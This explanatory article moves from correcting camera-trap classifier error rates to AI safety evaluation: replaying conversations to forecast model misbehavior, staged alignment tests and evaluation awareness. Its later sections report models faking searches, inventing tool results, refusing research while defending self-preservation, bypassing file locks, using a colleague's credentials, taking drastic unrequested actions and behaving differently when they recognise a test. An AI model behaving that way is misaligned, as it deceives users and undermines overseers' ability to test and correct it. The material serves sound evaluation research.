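Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct disease surveys for an imperfect test.

Suppose a species appears in 1% of pictures, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. It flags 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% of the pictures, and the formula gives the true share, (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 1%.

At a new site, the species again appears in 1% of pictures and the sensitivity is still 90%, but unfamiliar rocks and branches raise the false-positive rate to 6%. The classifier now flags 0.9% + 5.94% = 6.84%. An ecologist who corrects this with the old rates gets

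(6.84 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 5.5%

The species appears more than five times as common as it is. With the new site's own false-positive rate of 6%, the estimate is (6.84 − 6) ÷ (90 − 6) = 1%.

The classifier's ordinary scores would not look alarming. Its accuracy drops only from 97.9% to 94.0%, because nearly all the pictures show something else and it still classifies most of those correctly. If the species were absent from the new site, the classifier would still flag 6% of pictures, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 4.5%.

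Error rates therefore need to be measured where the classifier is used. The same arithmetic applies to any automated labeller, including software that grades AI models' answers for misbehavior.

### Drawing a local labelled sample

A local labelled sample is a small set of pictures, taken where the classifier will be used, that people label to check or adapt it. The sample should cover all the conditions in which the classifier will be used, so the random draw suggested earlier for the park with 200 cameras works well, provided the pictures span the whole season. Labelling only the pictures that are easiest to recognise would make the classifier seem more accurate than it is.

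At the new site in the example, 300 random pictures would contain about 18 false alarms instead of the six predicted by the old rate, a strong sign that the old rate no longer holds. But the sample would include only about three pictures of the animal, and its margin of error for the false-positive rate would be about 2.7 percentage points, which is too wide for a species that appears in 1% of pictures.

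For a rare species, the team can do better by sampling from the pictures the classifier flagged. Of 300 of these, about 40 (13.2%) would really show the animal. Since the classifier flags 6.84% of all pictures, it has correctly found the animal in about 0.0684 × 13.2%, or 0.90%, of them. The margin of error is about 0.26 points. Labelling pictures at random would take about 5,000 to match that. (Both calculations treat the pictures as independent, so bursts and repeated views from one camera would raise the numbers needed.)

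The remaining 0.1% of pictures show animals that the classifier missed, and a sample of flagged pictures contains none of those. Dividing 0.90% by the old sensitivity of 90% gives the correct 1% only if the sensitivity has not also changed. To check that, the team needs pictures of the animal that it found without the classifier's help.

### Setting a confidence threshold

The same sample can show how far to trust the classifier's confidence scores. BirdNET, a program that identifies thousands of bird species by sound, gives each detection a score between 0 and 1. In their 2024 guidelines, Wood and Kahl warn that these scores are not probabilities, although they look like them, and that the same score can correspond to different accuracy in different species. They suggest either reviewing detections above a chosen score by hand or converting the scores into probabilities.

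For the conversion, a researcher listens to a sample of one species' detections with a wide range of scores and notes which are correct. A statistical program then fits a curve to the results. If *c* is the score and *P* the probability that the detection is correct, one common form is

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

Suppose the fit gives *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, and the researcher wants each accepted detection to have at least a 90% chance of being correct. The score threshold is then 0.96. At a noisier site, where *a* might be −2, the threshold would be about 0.985, and a detection with a score of 0.96 would be correct only about 77% of the time. This may be one reason why a fixed 95% threshold did not correct the desert estimates.

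The right threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. McKibben notes that people looking for new populations of a rare species might want to keep low-confidence records, because a follow-up visit can check them. Alsini describes an automatic bait station for invasive wild dogs and foxes whose designers set the threshold at just 5%, accepting some wasted bait to miss fewer target animals.

### What adapting a classifier costs and gains

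If a better threshold is not enough, the team can train the classifier further on some of the local pictures and test it on the rest. The table shows several cases from Alsini's review.

| System and new conditions | Local labels used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat identification at six new sites | 500, for the detector only | 17.8% to 98.2% | 95.5% to 99.9% |
| Small Arctic mammals, new study areas | 3,276 across new areas and trap | 82.1% | 94.8% |
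| Small Arctic mammals, new type of trap | The same 3,276 | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| Filter for pictures with animals, one windy camera | One round, typically about 50 per class | 42% | 95% |

In the Arctic case, people labelled fewer than 1% of the more than 400,000 new pictures for the retraining. The project automatically accepts a label when the classifier's confidence in it is above 0.9. Retraining raised the share of such labels from 73.7% to 94.9%. At those rates, the pictures left for people to check would fall from about 105,000 to 20,000.

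The classifier for Australia's Wet Tropics shows the value of starting from a broad model. Its developers adapted SpeciesNet with a few hundred pictures of each species, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.909 in areas held out of training. A network trained from scratch on local pictures averaged 0.839, and its score varied widely between training runs. The unmodified SpeciesNet service scored 0.133, but that figure isn't comparable because the service chose from its full worldwide list of labels. A few hundred pictures per species comes to several thousand for 15 species, and there may not be a few hundred pictures of a rare animal.

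Labelling is often not the main expense. In a programme to control feral cats, according to Alsini, a classifier alone cut costs by 10%. Adding a mobile connection, which spares staff trips to collect memory cards, raised the saving to 80%.

Repairs also become less effective over time. The Texas classifier whose false alarms multiplied within two years scored perfectly again after its developers retrained it with a system that detects when the pictures have changed. A project without such a system can label a new sample of pictures each season.

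### Keeping people in the process

In *AI & Ecology*, Beery (2026) says her work has shifted since the 2018 desert study from automating labels towards systems that use human oversight where it matters most. She considers full autonomy error-prone, but argues that imperfect observations can still support sound conclusions if ecologists model the errors correctly.

How much time people save depends on which mistakes the software makes. In one study in Alsini's review, each animal the software missed added four times as much work for a reviewer as a correct label saved. On those figures, the software stops saving time overall once it misses more than one animal in five, even if all its other labels are correct.

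Human labels contain errors too. *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* examines snow leopard counts, in which researchers identify individual animals from photographs. When an observer fails to recognise a leopard already on the list, the count gains a "ghost", an animal that doesn't exist. Even experts made errors, though a third fewer than non-experts. A classifier that disagrees with an expert is therefore not always wrong. A team can have two people label part of its local sample to see how often they differ.

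Human review can make even a very inaccurate detector useful. *Automated acoustic detection of Geoffroy's spider monkey highlights tipping points* describes a search for the monkeys' whinnying calls in recordings from 341 sites. The software returned 2,977 real calls and 52,248 false detections, so about one detection in 19 was correct. The researchers checked the detections and confirmed monkeys at 64 sites. The process took eight weeks, whereas listening to all the recordings would have taken 20 years at eight hours a day.

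## Predicting ChatGPT's misbehavior by replaying real conversations

Ecologists find out how well a classifier works at a site by labelling pictures from that site. Before releasing a new model, an AI developer can do something similar with the real conversations it already has between users and the previous model. It can replay them with the new model and count how often the replies go wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI on successive versions of the GPT-5 models behind ChatGPT. Their forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change.

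### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and cut each conversation off right after the chosen message. The new, unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. Next they finalize the instructions for a grader, another AI model that checks each reply for each kind of misbehavior on the list. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

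This is like testing a new classifier on last season's pictures from the same cameras, except that a user's next message depends on the model's last reply, while a classifier doesn't affect the pictures it processes. The replayed conversations contain the old model's replies, and the new model adds only one reply. In early experiments, simulating several more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

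The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anything sent through OpenAI's coding agent or API, so its forecasts don't cover those uses.

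The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine involve deception or shirking, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the grader could also read the model's reasoning, which is the text it generates before answering.

### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI's usual safety test uses challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The camera-trap equivalent would be a test of pictures that earlier classifiers got wrong. Such a test is good at exposing weaknesses, but its error rate is a poor guide to how often a classifier would get ordinary pictures wrong.

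The challenging prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

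Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts involved extremist content. Every model passed all of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, simulation was right on nine of the remaining ten large changes and the prompts on seven. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine. Simulation therefore did better only on large changes, and part of that advantage came from prompts that had become too easy. But large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release.

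### No better overall than assuming no change

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the forecasts with a simpler no-change forecast, in which each kind of misbehavior stays as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures is also the no-change forecast.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, simulated forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
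|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation came closer in the first four rows and the no-change forecast in the last three. To score the forecasts, the researchers used a penalty based on probability. If *p* is the forecast share of replies and *q* the real share, the penalty is

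penalty = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

It is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and the same relative error raises it more for common misbehavior. For example, forecasting half the true rate raises it about ten times as much when the misbehavior happens 100 times per 100,000 replies as when it happens 10 times.

Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The team had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Simulation would have had the lower average if fabricated facts were excluded, but its disadvantage would have been much larger if the errors about tools were excluded instead.

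Simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, compares the two only on the categories with large changes. That comparison favors simulation, because a no-change forecast is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

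The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The typical error is more informative. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, which means between about 7 and 15 for a real rate of 10 per 100,000.

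### Forecasts registered twice and corrected afterwards

The researchers published their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the new forecasts shown in the table on April 20. This was after the release, but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its inputs, both of which had favored simulation. One was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

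The other mistake affected the comparison with the challenging prompts. To turn scores on these prompts into forecast rates, the team fitted a line for each category:

ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on the prompts) + β

Each line is based on only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Simulation had the lower penalty in six of nine categories. The correction raised the p-value for this comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

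### Calculator hacking, and where the errors came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Based on the forecast, the behavior should have almost disappeared, but it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

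A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment doesn't work like the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let *r*(5.4) be the real rate, and *r*(5.4→5.2) the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to conversations taken from GPT-5.2. Then

r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

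The first bracket measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel. If old conversations raise a forecast by 50% and the environment then halves it, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, which is closer than either error alone would leave it.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to this difference because it depends on how the browser tool works.

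A change in what people ask ChatGPT resembles a change in the mix of species, because the misbehavior rate changes even though the model is the same. A faulty environment is more like a change of equipment, such as recording the same mosquitoes with a different microphone. Unlike in the 2018 desert study, OpenAI could measure this second effect separately, because it can run the same conversation through two environments. To do the same, an ecologist would have to mount two kinds of camera side by side.

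A developer can replay GPT-5.4's own conversations only after its release, which is too late to correct the forecast, but it can run the same check on the old model beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, does this with GPT-5.5. The simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI now predicts changes by comparing simulations of the two models, so that an error common to both cancels out.

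This would have improved the harassment forecast. The simulations gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate than the direct forecast of 36.5. The same adjustment would have made some other forecasts worse, including the one for non-violent crime.

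Conversations also change while a model is in use. In a typical category, the weekly misbehavior rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks, so the variation did not come only from users. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, but they suspect that replaying only the most recent ones would work better.

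### Looking for misbehavior that nobody has named

A grader with a fixed list of misbehaviors can miss new kinds, just as a classifier with a fixed list of species can miss new species, so the method includes an audit. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misaligned behavior they know of in these ChatGPT releases. The test was retrospective and covered only this one, fairly common behavior.

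The audit of real conversations found no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4. The team calculated how common a behavior could be and still be missed. A behavior that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten unknown behaviors this common, the chance that any of them appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The team therefore concluded that no new misbehavior was that common. This assumes that the audit detects every behavior that occurs at least ten times, and its single success, with calculator hacking, is weak evidence for that.

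### Whether the model could tell a replay from real use

An AI model might behave better when it recognises a test, so the researchers used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's behavior in conventional tests, real conversations and replays. For the first, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record and asked whether it came from a test. For the second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. For the third, a monitor checked the reasoning for any thoughts about how people would grade or oversee the model.

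| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy labeled 5.1% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. On all three measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. When the copy identified conventional tests, it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The copy's labels show that a record contains clues, but they don't show whether the model acted on them.

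These replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its style. In replays run before a release, the earlier replies come from a different model. The comparison doesn't test whether the new model would detect this.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat is easier than replaying the work of a coding agent, which may use tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs and contact other services. The original files may have changed since then. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

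Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The imitator could see what happened in the original session, run harmless commands on a copy of the code from that date, look up earlier tool responses, and read from network services without changing anything. An AI judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and picked the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

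The researchers had revised the imitator's instructions over eight rounds and also tried to improve the judge. The simulations were easier to spot in later use. The judge chose the simulated session 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.6% for its successor in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol had some success. It predicted that serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, would occur more often than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company found increases of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation predicted an improvement. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

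But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The original sessions came from several models, so some of the gap between their rate and the simulated rates may reflect how readily each model comments on its situation. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% the better guide. It also found that reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in simulated and real use.

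### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models that users shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Using it is like testing a classifier on public pictures from another region. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the forecast rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

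*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the behavior did not exist when people wrote those messages. The forecasts were much worse for six categories tied to tools and longer tasks. The article describes the errors there as about 37 times larger. That figure may refer to differences between the rates. It can't refer to the factor by which forecasts missed, because that averaged only 3.6 across all the misaligned behaviors. WildChat has few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

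Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviors from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened the most.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models made by four developers and asked an OpenAI model to judge them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and for those the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether both methods measure a general tendency to behave well or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, and the second judge they tried, which gave nearly the same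 order, was also an OpenAI model.

### What a replay can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A once-in-ten-million failure has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion real messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to produce failures, then correcting for the uneven sampling, much as mapmakers give more weight to plots from under-sampled forest.

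Replaying old conversations would not help with uses that those conversations don't contain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The GPT-6 Astra report describes unusually difficult hacking exercises as central to the incident, and a random sample of ordinary chats would contain few or no such exercises. OpenAI presents simulation as an addition to deliberate attempts to provoke failures, not a replacement for them.

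The rates also depend on the grader. The same grader labels replies before and after the release, so a forecast can match the later figure perfectly while both are wrong. If the grader wrongly flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 each time, both rates will be too high by that amount. To correct for this, people need to check a sample of its decisions, as with a classifier's animal counts. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI acknowledges that its grader is less precise for fabricated facts, the category that hurt simulation's accuracy most relative to the no-change forecast. Graders may also miss deception if future models stop revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

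OpenAI is studying its own models with data that nobody else can examine. It registered its forecasts publicly and corrected errors that had favored its own method, which makes the results more credible, but outsiders still can't repeat the main test. For GPT-5.5, even OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its published forecasts with the real rates, because it had changed its simulation too much after publishing them.

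## Staged tests of AI misconduct: realism and models that recognise a test

Ordinary chats rarely give a model a chance to sabotage its developer's safety research, so replaying them reveals little about whether it would. Testers therefore stage the situation by inventing a workplace, giving the model tools and a task, and including an opportunity to misbehave. A grader then checks what the model did. The result is useful only if the model would act the same way in a real workplace, and a model that recognises the test might not.

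### An invented job at an AI company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models from 2025 in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers built the test on Petri, the Anthropic tool mentioned earlier, in which a second AI model, the evaluator, writes the users' messages and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls.

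The researchers varied the scenarios in four ways. The research could have a sensitive purpose, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or an ordinary one, such as improving their mathematics. The activity could be writing training examples, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. The research could change the tested model or a different one, and the tested model could work alone or with a user. In every scenario, the tested model could sabotage the research by deliberately doing the work badly.

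An AI grader, given notes on what good and bad work looks like in each scenario, flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed some of these runs and judged each one a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable explanation for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues therefore found no confirmed sabotage. But with no real cases, they had little to tune the grader on, so its recall is unknown.

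Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. They sometimes argued that self-preservation could be valid, or that a model should not help to train itself. The evaluator caused some of the refusals. It had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless mathematics task into one about doing pupils' homework for them. Removing those instructions reduced refusals by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them for the Opus preview.

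The evaluator can also go back and try a different approach when a model refuses or remarks that it is being tested, which makes it harder to count these remarks. Suppose a model makes such a remark in 30% of attempts, and the evaluator starts again up to twice when it does. Then 30% of runs contain at least one remark, but only 0.3³, or 2.7%, contain one in the final attempt. Averaging over the attempts within each run gives about 17%. Souly and colleagues report all three kinds of figure, because the final attempt alone would make a model seem much less suspicious of being tested than it was.

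### An unrealistic setting and a suspicious task

Across all the scenarios, the Opus preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

A model may suspect a test because the environment looks fake, for instance when a tool returns an implausible result. It may also find the task itself suspicious, however well the testers imitate the workplace. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks from real coding sessions at their own institute and had the evaluator stage them again. They then showed models one real and one staged session and asked which was the test. Because the tasks matched, any difference had to come from the environment, much as pasting one animal into several scenes isolates the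 effect of the background.

The best of the three models tested chose correctly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models identified staged sessions far more reliably when the scenario involved sabotage, and their output often described the situation as unusually sensitive. The simulated workplace was therefore fairly convincing, but the models could still recognise the test from the task.

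Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested. They reason that if real users set the same tasks, the model will be equally suspicious in deployment, so its behavior in the test will still be representative. That argument doesn't yet apply to many high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't use models for them, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test.

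### What changes when a test looks more real

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make Petri's scenes more convincing to newer models. Before each move, the evaluator drafts four versions of it. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The evaluator revises the drafts, and the copy picks the most convincing one.

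To measure realism, the researchers had the tested model compare staged and real transcripts, as OpenAI's judge did with coding sessions. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model rated the staged transcript as more realistic, so 50% is again the ideal. The researchers also had AI judges score how concerning the model's behavior was.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard test | Win rate, revised test | Concerning behavior after revision |
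|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Increased |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Increased |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Decreased |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Increased |

For every model, the scenes became longer, more gradual and less blatant. GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in the standard tests consisted largely of drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. Those scenes combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic versions did not combine these, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was explicit in the standard tests, but it went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its own reasoning. The standard tests had therefore overestimated GPT-5.5's concerning behavior and underestimated Sonnet 4.6's.

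Part of the change may also come from scenes straying from their purpose. The score for how closely GPT-5.5's tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell less for the other models. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer tests with many restarts, they found more concerning behavior, but the scenes were less realistic.

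Running the models in coding tests inside the real software that developers use, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5's only from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for the other three models were too small to be statistically reliable. Even when the scene began with a real user's request, no single technique brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The 2025 models were much worse at recognising the staged environment. The two studies used different software and comparisons, but newer models do seem to be better at this.

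### Little misconduct, or little opportunity

Greater realism can also make misconduct almost disappear. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a framework by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) for auditing Google's Gemini agents. With more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave, Gram measured almost no sabotage. The earlier, higher rates may have been partly a product of the test. But fewer nudges can also mean fewer opportunities, because

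measured rate = share of tests with an opportunity × share of those in which the model takes it

and a low result can come from either factor.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions from a public collection, cut them off partway through, and had an evaluator continue them using Gram's less pushy instructions. In one scenario, the model's own login fails and a colleague's is stored nearby. The three models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of tests, but in some tests they never came across it. If they had found it in only half the tests, they would have used it in 2% to 12% of the tests where they found it.

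The continued sessions looked realistic to a judge model. Compared with other real sessions, they had a win rate of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the sessions they came from. Scenes that the evaluator built from scratch scored 0.29. But these rates come from ten source sessions, and the judge was a separate, cheaper model. The tested models might have been better at recognising a test, although they mentioned a possible test in only 5 of 900 runs.

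Another of Lim and Neo's scenarios shows how a test can overstate misconduct. Three models had to change a file that turned out to be locked, and they got around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs. When the researchers added a written rule against editing locked files, two models stopped entirely, and the third, Kimi K3, still got around the lock in 13% of runs. Without the rule, the models may have taken the lock for a fault that needed fixing, so the first figures are a poor measure of willingness to break rules.

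Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that a scene was contrived. It tended to treat the scene as a puzzle that called for unconventional solutions, or as a simulation in which nothing had consequences. Testers therefore can't assume that the amount of misconduct in a staged test is either a minimum or a maximum for the amount in real use.

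### Whether recognising a test changes behavior

If models behave better in the runs where they mention a test, recognising the test may not be the cause. A crude temptation might both reveal the test and make the right choice obvious. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the model's awareness of the test while keeping the scenario the same.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of evidence in open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the activations for the two prompts in a pair, the average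 difference between them gives a direction:

v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

The score of a new prompt *x* is *a(x)* · *v*, with *v* scaled to length one. A higher score means the prompt looks more like real use. In all six models, at the best layer, a random real chat scored above a random test question more than 70% of the time, so the models' activations carry information about whether a prompt is a test.

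This score hardly predicted whether the models' answers showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of it, and the correlation between the score and a judge's rating of awareness never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, that correlation was weaker than the strongest one the researchers got with random directions.

Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models by pushing their activations towards the "evaluator" end while the models wrote. The rating of awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. An internal signal can thus affect what a model writes even when the two are almost uncorrelated. However, the experiment measured talk about being tested, not misconduct.

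Other experiments measured how interventions changed behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes an experiment that removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated. Its covert behaviour increased, so awareness had been making the model look better than it was. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* used a model trained to add harmless notes to its code when it was being tested. Steering made it write code in tests as it would in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used another model, trained to produce a marker during tests. Telling it that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed worked much less well, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

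Steering is harder to interpret in ordinary models than in these two trained models, where researchers had deliberately linked behavior to awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a direction meant to represent awareness may overlap with one that directly controls refusals. If steering then makes a model less cautious, it may have weakened refusals rather than made the model believe the situation is real.

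A model's behavior can also depend on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with a set of safety test prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Suppressing all awareness of being tested could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind of awareness was more common. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, seemed better at detecting signs of a test. Such a model might misbehave to please researchers who it thinks are looking for misbehavior.

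### Opportunities that exist only in deployment

Even a very realistic test has to be safe, while a useful deployment gives a model at least some power to do harm. A scheming model, one that hides its aims until it can act on them, could look for that difference. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* explains that this is hard to rule out because developers can't directly measure whether a model recognises deployment without deploying it, and they can't safely deploy it until they know it isn't scheming.

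*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, an essay from 2026, argues that such a model would not need to recognise tests at all. It would only need to recognise some real situations. Suppose it notices a clue, such as a detail that would be extremely expensive to fake. By Bayes' rule,

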